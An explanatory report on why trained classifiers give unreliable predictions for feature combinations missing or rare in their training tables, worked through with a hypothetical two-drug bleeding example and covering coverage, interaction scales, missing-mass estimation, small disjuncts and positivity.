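# Why learned classifiers fail on feature combinations missing from their training data, and the safety risk

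## Tabular data, classifiers and feature combinations

Tabular data are records in rows and columns, such as a hospital's patient register or a bank's loan book. Each row describes one case, and each column holds one feature, which may be a number (age, income) or a category (blood group, region). One further column holds the label, the outcome to predict for future cases, such as whether a patient bled or a borrower defaulted. A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a category for the label, usually by first computing a probability for each category.

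A programmer can write such a function by hand. A learned classifier comes out of training instead, a procedure that searches a family of candidate functions for one that fits the table. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Tabular Data*, a survey of the field, write the search in this general form:

minimise over f: Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + Ω(f)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of row i, yᵢ for its label and f(xᵢ) for the prediction. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and Ω(f) is a penalty on complicated functions. Without the penalty, training means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training rows. The goal is to predict well on new rows, and Jiang and colleagues add the condition that these should come from the same distribution as the training rows, meaning that the same process generates them with the same frequencies.

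That condition can fail even when every entry in a new row looks ordinary. A patient's age and medications may each appear in the training data but never in the same row, so the data doesn't show what happens to such patients. The classifier still returns a prediction, and in medicine or lending a wrong one can be harmful.

### Two drugs and severe bleeding

A hypothetical hospital has a table of 10,000 patients. For each patient, the table records whether they took drug A, whether they took drug B, and whether they then had a severe bleed. The two drugs are the features and the bleed is the label.

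| Drugs taken | Patients | Severe bleeds | Share who bled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,000 | 120 | 2% |
| A only | 2,500 | 100 | 4% |
| B only | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| Both | 0 | none on record | unknown |

A doctor now proposes to give a patient both drugs, a combination the hospital has never used. What probability of a severe bleed should a classifier trained on this table return?

For any other patient, one could look up the past rate. For example, of the 2,500 earlier patients who took A alone, 100 bled. The new patient has no past rate to look up because no earlier patient took both drugs. The table is large enough that chance is a poor explanation for this gap. A quarter of the patients took A and 15% took B, so if doctors had prescribed the drugs independently, about 375 patients would have received both. Any estimate for the fourth line has to come from elsewhere, and common types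 of model trained on the same 10,000 rows give different estimates.

### Coverage and support

A combination is a set of values that two or more features take in the same row, such as drug A = yes and drug B = yes. A t-way combination involves exactly t features, so this example is a 2-way combination, or pair. *AutoGrable* (Cucumides and Geerts, 2026), a paper on turning tables into graphs, groups rows into cells, where two rows share a cell exactly when they agree in every chosen column. The number of rows in a cell is the amount of direct evidence about that combination. An empty cell has no observed label frequencies, so *AutoGrable* substitutes those of the whole training table. For the two drugs, this would give a risk of 2.95%, which is lower than the risk for either drug alone.

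A table has marginal coverage when each value of each feature appears somewhere in it, and joint coverage when the values also appear together. The two-drug table has marginal coverage, since 2,500 rows show a patient on A and 1,500 show a patient on B, but it lacks joint coverage because no row shows a patient on both. Inspecting the columns one at a time will not reveal this gap. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines when a medical prediction model built on one group of patients can be used for another. The paper suggests this kind of inspection as a first check, but adds that it is incomplete.

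Inspecting the columns two at a time doesn't generally help either, because every pair of values can be present while a 3-way combination is missing. For example, if the hospital also recorded kidney disease, the table could contain patients on both drugs, patients on A with kidney disease and patients on B with kidney disease, but nobody with all three.

Coverage is a property of a table, whereas support is the set of values and combinations that the process behind the table produces with a probability above zero. If the hospital has a rule against prescribing A and B together, the pair lies outside the support, and another million rows from the same hospital would leave the cell empty. If its doctors do prescribe the pair, but only once in fifty thousand patients, it lies inside the support, and a larger table would eventually contain it. A classifier trained on the present table must extrapolate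 in either case, which Meijerink and colleagues describe as "guessing", but collecting more rows from the hospital can help only if the pair lies inside the support.

### Missing, rare and impossible combinations

A cell can be empty because the combination never occurs or because the sample missed it. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019), a paper on generating artificial populations for transport models, distinguishes the two cases. A "structural zero" is a combination that never occurs in the population, such as a small child with a driving licence. A "sampling zero" is one that occurs in the population but is missing from the survey.

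For classifiers the useful terms are these:

- A missing combination can occur in use but appears in no training row. The pair of drugs in the table above is one.
- A rare combination appears in too few training rows for a good estimate of its outcome rate. Had ten patients taken both drugs and none of them bled, the true risk could easily be 10%, because ten patients at that risk all escape a bleed about 35% of the time.
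- An impossible combination cannot occur in the world. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) gives the example of a person under five with a doctorate.

The word "structural" causes some confusion because some fields use it in a stronger sense than others. A structural zero is a combination that cannot occur. Meijerink and colleagues use the word more weakly when they describe structural reasons for an absence. One of their examples is a hospital that does not treat patients with tumours in the oropharynx (the part of the throat behind the mouth), although such patients exist elsewhere. A rule against prescribing two drugs together is structural only in this weaker sense, because it keeps the pair out of one hospital's records but does not prevent it from occurring at another.

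Sometimes a combination is "impossible" only because a modeller decided to treat it that way. Garrido and colleagues mention the convention that children under 15 have no income, which is convenient but strictly false. Marking the cell for patients taking both drugs as impossible, because no doctor would prescribe the pair, is the same kind of decision, and it becomes wrong if a doctor ever prescribes both.

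### Interaction

The table supplies three of the four bleeding rates. How far they are a guide to the fourth depends on interaction, which is present when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. This definition is incomplete until one names a scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, treat trials that assign patients at random to neither, one or both of two treatments, which gives the same four cells. Write p₀₀ for the rate with neither treatment, p₁₀ for A only, p₀₁ for B only and p₁₁ for both. Interaction is then:

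- on the risk scale, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where 0 means no interaction;
- on the risk-ratio scale, (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁), where 1 means no interaction;
- on the odds scale, the same ratio with the odds p / (1 − p) in place of each p.

Suppose 7% of patients on both drugs would bleed. On the risk scale the drugs do not interact, because A adds two percentage points to the base rate of 2%, B adds three, and together they add five. On the risk-ratio scale they do interact, because A doubles the base rate and B multiplies it by 2.5, so without interaction the two together would multiply it by five, to 10%. The interaction measure is 0.7 (7% divided by 10%) instead of 1. More generally, Walter and Belo state that the absence of interaction on one scale directly implies its presence on another, though this holds only if both treatments have some effect. Anyone who says that two drugs do not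 interact therefore has to say on which scale, and the table cannot confirm the claim on any scale while its fourth cell is empty.

A hospital register also differs from a trial in that doctors chose which patients received which drug, so differences in observed rates between its cells may partly reflect differences between the patients. When people discuss the "effect" of a classifier's feature, they usually mean only this kind of difference in observed rates.

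### Combinatorial distribution shift and its neighbours

In machine learning, "dataset shift" means any change in the joint distribution of features and labels between training and use, as in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022). The term covers many different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

One case is a value outside the observed range. If the drug table had a column for age and all 10,000 patients were adults, the classifier would face this problem when applied to a 16-year-old. Meijerink and colleagues discuss the same case and point out that the prediction may still be sound if the shape the model assumes for the effect of age, such as a straight line, continues to hold below 18. The problem is easy to detect by comparing the patient's age with the column's minimum.

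A category that never occurred in training causes a more severe problem. If a patient takes a new drug C, or has a tumour at a site that the training hospital never treated, a model that uses this feature has learned nothing about the new value. Meijerink and colleagues state that their model cannot make predictions for such patients.

The relation between features and label can also change while the features stay the same. If the hospital starts giving a protective medicine to everyone on drug A without recording it in the table, the bleeding rate for A alone might fall from 4% to 2%. The classifier would still predict 4%, despite having plenty of training rows for A alone, because those rows predate the change. Meijerink and colleagues call the requirement that this relation stay the same "transportability", and list unrecorded changes in treatment among the ways to violate it.

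The first patient on both drugs fits none of these descriptions. The training data include each drug separately, and the relation between the drugs and bleeding may not have changed. The pair may always have carried the same risk, but nobody had observed it. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) call this a combinatorial distribution shift, in which the training data cover the features separately but the cases met in use include pairs that the training data do not cover. The paper assumes that the best possible prediction for any given pair is the same in training and in use, which rules out a changed relation. It then divides all pairs into four blocks, of which training covers three. The two-drug table is the smallest example, with one cell in each block.

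Other papers use different names for nearly the same problem. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) calls it "compositional shift". Under this definition, every combination met in use consists of attribute values that each occurred in training, but at least one of the combinations did not occur there. The paper's running example is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures. Training includes waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and the test adds waterbirds on land. This closely parallels the drug table, except that one of the two attributes, the kind of bird, is what the classifier must predict, whereas both drugs are inputs. Mahajan and colleagues also distinguish their problem from the more common one in which all four groups occur in training but some are much smaller than others. This report calls the first kind of combination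 missing and the second kind rare. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) uses a third name, "combination shift", and illustrates it with coloured images of handwritten digits, training on 15 of 50 combinations and testing on the rest.

### Why a random test set misses the gap

The usual way to find out how well a classifier works is to set aside some rows at random before training and to measure the error on them afterwards. From the drug table one might hold out 2,000 rows. On average they will comprise 1,200 patients on neither drug, 500 on A and 300 on B. They will comprise no patient on both, whatever the draw, because the table has none to give. The expected test error is thus a weighted average:

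0.60 × error (neither) + 0.25 × error (A only) + 0.15 × error (B only) + 0 × error (both)

Two classifiers can agree on the three occupied cells but predict different risks for patients on both drugs, 7% from one and 70% from the other. Their test scores will be identical. Cross-validation, which repeats the test with a different part of the table held out each time, can't distinguish them either, because the whole table contains no patients on both drugs. The score is a fair estimate for future patients only if they take the drugs in the same proportions as past ones. That stops being true once doctors begin to prescribe the pair, because the fourth cell's weight is then no longer zero.

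Testing is little better at catching errors on rare combinations. If ten of the 10,000 patients had taken both drugs, a test set of 2,000 rows would contain two of them on average, and about one time in nine it would contain none. A classifier that got two such rows wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which would be easy to miss.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis that draws heavily on aviation, proposes testing classifiers on feature combinations deliberately removed from the training data. The tester first trains and tests the classifier on an ordinary random split to get a baseline. The tester then picks a row and two of its features at random, removes every row that shares both values from the training data, retrains the classifier, and tests it on the removed rows. The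 tester repeats this for other choices (20 times in the thesis's sample code) and requires performance to stay within some margin of the baseline (10% in the code). This test is much harder than a random split, and it can expose a classifier that generally performs badly on new combinations.

Testing a classifier on combinations withheld from its training data has limits, as the drug table shows. Withholding the patients on A only leaves no patients on A in the training data, so the test becomes one of an unseen category instead of an unseen combination. The same is true of B. Only the patients on neither drug can be withheld without removing any individual value from the training data, and a classifier's performance on them is weak evidence about the risk of taking both drugs. Wider tables offer many more combinations to withhold, but only ones whose outcomes have already been recorded.

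## How combinations come to be missing or rare

A full combination gives a value for every feature, so twenty yes/no features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. A training table of 100,000 rows can contain at most 9.5% of them. If all were equally likely, repeats would reduce this to about 9.1%, and about ten out of eleven new cases would have a full combination that appears in no training row.

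Classifiers can still work well on such tables, because an outcome often depends on only a few features at a time, and there are far fewer combinations of a few features than of all of them. Twenty binary features form 190 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 760 combinations in total. In general, k features with v values each have C(k, t) × vᵗ possible t-way combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t features out of k.

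| Combination | Choices of features | Possible combinations | Average rows per combination, in a table of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 190 | 760 | 25,000 |
| 3-way | 1,140 | 9,120 | 12,500 |
| 4-way | 4,845 | 77,520 | 6,250 |
| Full (20-way) | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

Some small combinations are much rarer than the average, because most real features don't split evenly between yes and no. Suppose three drugs are each taken by 1% of patients, independently of one another. Any two will occur together in about ten rows out of 100,000. All three will occur together in one patient in a million, so the table will probably contain no such patient. Combinations are also rarer, on average, when features have more values. If each of the twenty features had ten values, there would be 19,000 possible pairs and more than 48 million 4-way combinations.

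### Absence by chance

Let p be the probability that a row shows a particular combination. One row lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the n rows of a table are independent draws from the same process, all of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation holds for small p because the logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p. The product np is the expected number of rows containing the combination. When that number is one, the combination is absent from 37% of tables, and when it is three, from 5%.

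For example, suppose the hospital's doctors prescribe drugs A and B together to one patient in 50,000. A table of 10,000 patients would contain an expected 0.2 cases of the pair, so there is an 82% chance that it contains none. The hospital would need records from about 150,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing the pair at least once.

A single rare combination affects few patients, but a table can lack many such combinations. Suppose a hospital records every drug each patient takes and treats the whole list as one combination. Suppose also that 1,000 of these lists each occur in one patient in 50,000, so that 2% of patients have one of them. A table of 10,000 patients will lack 819 of the 1,000 lists on average, and about 1.6% of future patients will have one of the missing lists. In practice, the hospital can't calculate this share because it doesn't know how many lists exist or how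 likely each one is.

A method for estimating this share without knowing the probabilities goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

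(number of combinations that appear exactly once) / n

To see why this works, take a combination with probability p. It appears exactly once in n rows with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n, it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average. It adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass on average, because it counts only if it is absent from all n rows. The two differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for any combination that is at all likely to be missing. In the example, about 164 of the 1,000 lists would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 164 / 10,000, or 1.6%, as it should be.

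The estimate is fairly precise in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, which for 10,000 rows means a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. The missing mass also varies little between samples. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that it exceeds its average by two percentage points or more is below 2% for a sample of this size. But an error of 0.8 points is large when the true share is half a percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no estimator gets the ratio of estimate to truth right for every distribution, however large the sample.

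The formula requires each row to count towards exactly one combination, as it does when the hospital treats a patient's whole list of drugs as one combination. A patient on five drugs has ten pairs of drugs, so applying the formula to pairs would estimate the average number of unseen pairs per patient, and some patients may have several.

The more important condition is that future cases come from the same process as the training rows. In the two-drug table, no combination appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. That estimate is accurate as long as doctors never prescribe the two drugs together, but it doesn't show whether that will change.

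### Absence by selection

Chance cannot explain the empty cell in the two-drug table. If doctors had prescribed the drugs independently, we would expect about 375 patients to be on both, and the probability of finding none would be about 1 in 10¹⁶⁶. Something about how the hospital treats people must have kept patients from being on both drugs.

The pair may be missing from the data for reasons unrelated to bleeding, such as the two drugs treating conditions that seldom occur in the same person, or doing the same job so that nobody needs both. But doctors may also avoid the pair because they know or suspect that it causes severe bleeds. In that case, its absence is evidence about the outcome.

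A hypothetical example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that 100 pairs of drugs would each be common if doctors prescribed each drug independently of the other, and that ten of the pairs are dangerous. Doctors avoid nine of the ten dangerous pairs and, for unrelated reasons, nine of the 90 harmless ones. The table then contains 82 pairs, one of them dangerous, and is missing 18, nine of them dangerous. Someone who judged the missing pairs by those in the table would expect about 1% to be dangerous, but 50% are. A larger table from the same hospital would still lead to the 1% estimate.

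Selection can also keep some cases out of the training data entirely. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. If it refuses everyone with both large debts and a new job because it expects them to default, its repayment data will include people with either feature but nobody with both.

Selection often makes a combination rare rather than absent, and the remaining cases can be misleading. Suppose doctors give A and B together only to ten young patients with no history of bleeding. The recorded outcomes will probably be good, but they come from an unusually robust group. Extra care can also make recorded outcomes misleadingly good. Pneumonia patients with asthma, for example, had a low recorded death rate because hospitals treated them more intensively.

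An analyst can look for selection by comparing a combination's actual count with the count expected if the features were independent. If the expected count is 375 and the actual count is zero, the features are clearly dependent, but if the expected count is 0.4, a count of zero is unremarkable. Between these extremes, the number of comparisons matters, since among 1,000 pairs with an expected count of three, about 50 will be empty by chance. Even clear dependence doesn't show whether the doctors were avoiding harm, and finding that out generally requires asking them.

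### What a few rows can show

Suppose again that ten patients have taken both drugs and that none of them bled. A one-sided 95% upper bound expresses how high the true rate could plausibly be. It is the rate u at which ten patients would all escape a bleed exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − u)¹⁰ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

With no events in n rows, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

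| Rows, with no events | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

If events occurred, the bound is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. One bleed among ten patients gives a bound of about 39%. Drug B alone carries a 5% risk. To show with this confidence that the pair's risk is below that, the hospital would need 59 patients on both drugs with no bleeds. These bounds assume that the patients are independent and typical of those who will take the pair in future. The second assumption fails if doctors picked the ten for their low risk.

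An estimate based on few rows is also sensitive to recording errors. If a clerk wrongly records one bleed among the ten patients, the observed rate rises from 0% to 10%, whereas the same mistake among the 2,500 patients on A alone would change that rate by 0.04 percentage points. The survey *Mining with Rarity* (Weiss, 2004) notes that a learned classifier may likewise be unable to tell whether a pattern seen in only a few rows is a true exception or a recording error.

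### Pooling with similar rows

Pooling the rare combination with similar rows can give a steadier estimate. The hospital could combine its ten patients on both drugs with the 1,500 on B alone. The larger group reduces variance, the amount by which the estimate changes from one sample to another. But patients on B alone may not have the same risk as patients on both drugs, so pooling can introduce bias, an error that stays the same however many samples one draws.

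Whether pooling helps depends on the true risk, which is unknown. If the risk for patients on both drugs is 7%, pooling cuts the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 8.1 percentage points, using the ten patients alone, to 2.1. If the risk is 20%, pooling raises the typical error from 12.6 points to 14.9, and nearly all of the 14.9 points is bias toward underestimating the risk. The hospital can't tell from ten patients which case it is in, because even at a risk of 20% there is an 11% chance that none of the ten has a bleed.

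A compromise is to let the similar group count for a fixed number of rows:

estimate = (k + m × q) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of events among the n rows with the combination, q is the rate in the similar group, and m is the weight given to that rate, measured in rows. With q = 5% and m = 20, if ten patients took both drugs and none bled, the estimate is 3.3%. If the hospital later had 1,000 patients on both drugs and 200 of them had bled, the estimate would be 19.7%, and the choice of q and m would hardly matter. For rare combinations it matters a lot, as does the choice of which rows count as similar. Every learned classifier depends on these choices in some form, but they usually go unstated.

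### Small disjuncts

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem in the 1980s and 1990s under the name "small disjuncts". Many classifiers of the time were sets of rules, such as "predict a bleed if the patient takes A and has kidney disease, or takes B and is over 80". Each alternative joined by "or" is a disjunct. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a sequence of questions, is equivalent to a set of such rules, one for each endpoint. Holte, Acker and Porter defined a disjunct's size as the number of training rows it classifies correctly in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (1989). They and others found that small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones, but each of these early studies covered only one or two datasets.

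Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, extended the work to thirty datasets of 57 to 21,280 rows. For each dataset they grew decision trees with the program C4.5 and counted how many errors on held-out rows came from rules of each size. In most experiments they switched off pruning, which removes branches with little support, because pruning hides the effect.

A table of 435 members of the US House of Representatives and their votes illustrates the pattern. The tree had 50 rules, 45 of which correctly classified fewer than ten training rows each. Rules of size 0 to 4 produced 73% of the errors on held-out rows but only 5.1% of the correct answers. The overall error rate was 6.9%, so these small rules were wrong about half the time and the others about 2% of the time. Rules of size 0 arise because C4.5 creates a branch for every possible value of a feature, even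 if no training row that reaches that point in the tree has that value. Such a branch is a rule for a missing combination.

To compare datasets, Weiss and Hirsh defined a measure called error concentration. It is 100 if the smallest rules produce all the errors, 0 if errors fall evenly across rules of every size, and −100 if the largest rules produce them all. It averaged 47.1 across the thirty datasets and ranged from 4.0 to 87.4. The ten datasets with the highest values all had overall error rates below 10%, while the other twenty had error rates above 15%. So when a classifier had a low overall error rate, its errors tended to come from rules based on little data. In Weiss's longer account, *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, a ninefold increase in training rows raised error concentration in 27 of the thirty datasets, apparently because trees learn the common cases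 first.

Pruning is a form of pooling because it moves the cases from a deleted small rule to a larger one. It lowered the average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5% and error concentration from 47.1 to 33.5. But it also made the larger rules less accurate, which did harm when the classifier could decline to answer in doubtful cases. When Weiss used only the largest rules, enough to cover half of the training rows, and left all other cases unclassified, the error rate was 12.9% with pruning and 11.4% without it.

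These figures may not apply to current models, because they come from single decision trees, which have since been largely replaced by ensembles of many trees. They also don't prove that scarcity causes the errors. An unpruned tree keeps splitting until each endpoint contains only one class, so in noisy regions it creates many rules that each cover few examples. Those regions would be hard to predict even with plenty of data.

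### Error rates on rare subgroups

An experiment at the University of York separated the effect of scarcity from that of difficulty, using images of handwritten digits instead of tables. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell even digits from odd ones. They then discarded about 80% of the examples of one digit, retrained the network and compared its error rate on that digit with the rate when the digit was common. They repeated this 30 times for each of the ten digits. Every digit had a higher error rate when it was rare, by a factor of between 1.6 (for zeros) and 5.1 (for nines). The network still had thousands of examples of both classes, so a check of the class totals would not have revealed the problem.

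An average can hide a subgroup's errors even when the subgroup isn't rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examines the common assumption that choosing the most accurate model is safe for use in new settings, such as another hospital. People assume this because, across many models, those that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate elsewhere.

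For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of images to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on all the new images had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used OODSelect to search for a subset of the new images on which this correlation was as low as possible. The method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation, with a penalty that keeps the subset near a chosen size. The researchers measured the final correlation on other models to check that the result did not depend on the models used in the search.

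Researchers found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, on which models that had done better in the old setting tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60). The same search on other datasets gave smaller subsets. With a correlation of −0.3 as the threshold, the largest was about 6% of a collection of sketches, 25% of a set of wildlife photographs and half of a set of online comments. Random subsets kept a strongly positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so neither sampling noise nor general difficulty explains the result.

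MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about the paper, quotes one of its authors as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The range matches the subset sizes in the paper, but the claim is stronger than the paper's evidence. A negative correlation across hundreds of models doesn't imply that the best model on average is the worst on the subset. The subsets were also found by searching for bad cases, and a hospital might struggle to recognise them. For example, one category of lung-lining abnormality had a prevalence of 68% in the X-ray subset and 61% in the full collection.

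The paper covers images and text. It attributes the failures to spurious correlations, patterns that help in the training setting but mislead elsewhere. The failures often involve unfamiliar combinations. In the wildlife photographs, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images outside it, such as centred bobcats in daylight, resembled the training data.

When the subgroups are known in advance, evaluators can report the error rate for each one, but a rare subgroup also has few test rows. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting models that rely on misleading features, in datasets where most of the minority groups had only two examples. The researchers chose between versions of each model by their average accuracy across groups on validation data, which are rows set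 aside for such choices. These scores substantially overestimated accuracy on the test data and sometimes led to the wrong choice. With so few examples, a model can score well by chance. One that is right about a group half of the time has a one in four chance of classifying both examples correctly, and among twenty such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 99.7%.

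## Why training data do not determine the answer for a missing combination

When a combination has only a few training rows, the data give a poor estimate of its outcome rate, and when it has none, they give no estimate. If a rule fits the training data, changing only its answer for the missing combination produces another rule that fits equally well.

A simplified version of the two-drug table shows this. Suppose that patients on neither drug never bleed and that patients on A alone or B alone always do. Two different rules then match every training row:

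| Drug A | Drug B | Training label | Rule "A or B" | Rule "exactly one of A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no bleed | no bleed | no bleed |
| yes | no | bleed | bleed | bleed |
| no | yes | bleed | bleed | bleed |
| yes | yes | none on record | bleed | no bleed |

"A or B" is correct if each drug causes bleeding whatever else the patient takes, while "exactly one" is correct if the drugs cancel each other out. Statisticians call the answer for the fourth line non-identifiable, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the process behind the training data would not determine it.

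Each missing combination doubles the number of yes/no rules that fit the training data. Twenty yes/no features can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, so a table of 100,000 rows leaves at least 948,576 combinations without a row. If the table is noise-free, at least 2⁹⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ yes/no rules agree with it.

### XOR and grue

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an even smaller example. The true label equals a feature x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 in every training row. The rule "x₁" fits perfectly, but so does "x₁ XOR x₂", which returns 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. If x₂ is always 1 when the classifier is used, the XOR rule is wrong every time. The same reasoning applies to the two-drug table. The difference is that the table contains every value and lacks only the pair, while here the value x₂ = 1 is itself missing from training.

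The paper illustrates this with a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Nothing in the training data rules out a network that swaps the two animals when the pixel is yellow, and such a network would be nearly as easy to build. Nobody seriously expects this to happen, but standard learning theory cannot explain why it doesn't, because it assumes the same distribution in training and in use. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows less contrived failures, in which neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside its range.

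Aaronson and colleagues treat the pixel example as a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" if it is blue until then and green thereafter. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first claim implies that emeralds will be green in 2030 and the second implies that they will be blue.

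Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language one starts with. The usual objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. But to people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would mean "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", which also mentions a date. The evidence is the same in both languages, so the preference for "green" must come from something other than the evidence.

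### A flat likelihood

Real bleeds are not certain, so a classifier usually estimates probabilities. Logistic regression, a standard model for this, adds up contributions on the log-odds scale. Let a be 1 for patients on drug A and 0 for others, and define b in the same way for drug B. With a term for interaction, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

Fitting means choosing the coefficients that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded outcomes. For the two-drug table, the logarithm of the likelihood is a sum over the four cells:

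Σ [k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of patients in a cell, k is the number who bled and p is the model's risk for that cell. Setting β₀ = −3.89, β₁ = 0.71 and β₂ = 0.95 reproduces the observed rates of 2%, 4% and 5%. The remaining coefficient, β₃, multiplies ab, which is 0 in all 10,000 rows because no patient took both drugs. The fourth cell has n = 0 and k = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum whatever p is.

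| β₃ | Predicted risk on both drugs | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4% | −1,305.9 |
| −0.36 | 7% | −1,305.9 |
| 0 | 9.7% | −1,305.9 |
| 3.08 | 70% | −1,305.9 |

The likelihood is flat in β₃, so something other than the data has to fix its value. A common choice is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Since β₃ affects only the penalty, its best value is exactly 0, however weak the penalty is. Leaving the interaction term out of the model has the same effect, but makes the choice easy to overlook.

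A Bayesian analysis replaces the penalty with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Suppose the prior for β₃ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the other coefficients. After 10,000 rows, the distribution for β₃ is unchanged. With the other coefficients at their fitted values, the 95% range for the risk to a patient on both drugs is 1.5% to 43%. With a prior standard deviation of 2, the range is 0.2% to 84%. A million more rows from the same hospital would make the estimates of the other three coefficients more precise but would not change the distribution for β₃ if the hospital's doctors never prescribe the two drugs together.

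Some software warns about this. When the data cannot determine every coefficient of a linear model, the statistical language R drops columns until the data determine the rest. According to R Documentation's *predict.lm*, predictions from such a model make sense only for new rows whose columns obey the same linear relations as those in the training data. It calls other rows "non-estimable". An example in *Estimability Tools for Package Developers* fits one linear model twice to the same data, with the columns in a different order, and compares six predictions. Three agree exactly. The other three, all for non-estimable rows, are 23, 5 and 8 with one order and 47, −19 and 14 with the other.

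### Positivity

The two-drug table violates a condition that researchers who estimate treatment effects from medical records call positivity, or overlap. The condition requires every kind of patient in the population to have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. In symbols, Pr(A = a | Z = z) must be above zero for every treatment a and every set of patient characteristics z that occurs. If z is "takes drug B", the chance of taking drug A is zero at this hospital, so its records cannot show what A does to patients on B.

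Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call a violation deterministic when the missing cases never occur in the population, which makes the effect non-identifiable. They call it stochastic when the sample lacks those cases by chance, which only makes the effect hard to estimate. In their example table, all 15 people with a certain pair of characteristics received the treatment. They could come from a population where such people always receive it, or from one where each has a 1% chance of not receiving it. In the second population, 15 such people would all receive the treatment 86% of the time, so we can't tell the two populations apart from the table without background knowledge.

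Under a deterministic violation, even complete knowledge of the covered cases doesn't determine the answer for the missing ones. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) considers HIV trials that admitted only patients whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was below a threshold. An analyst who knew exactly how the treatment effect varied with the count below the threshold would still need a further assumption to infer anything about the effect above it.

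Flexible machine learning does not solve this problem, because it removes assumptions without adding data. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, the analyst must estimate each person's chance of treatment and divide by it. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives usable estimates if each endpoint of a tree must contain at least ten rows of data. With a minimum of five, the calculation can require dividing by zero. Choosing the minimum that works therefore means making an assumption about which people are alike.

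Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, stress that positivity concerns treatments and patient characteristics jointly. In their data on pesticide exposure, five of the seven pesticide classes correlate above 0.8 with another class. Exposure to each class varies widely by itself, but a policy that cuts only one class soon produces mixtures that hardly anyone in the data experienced.

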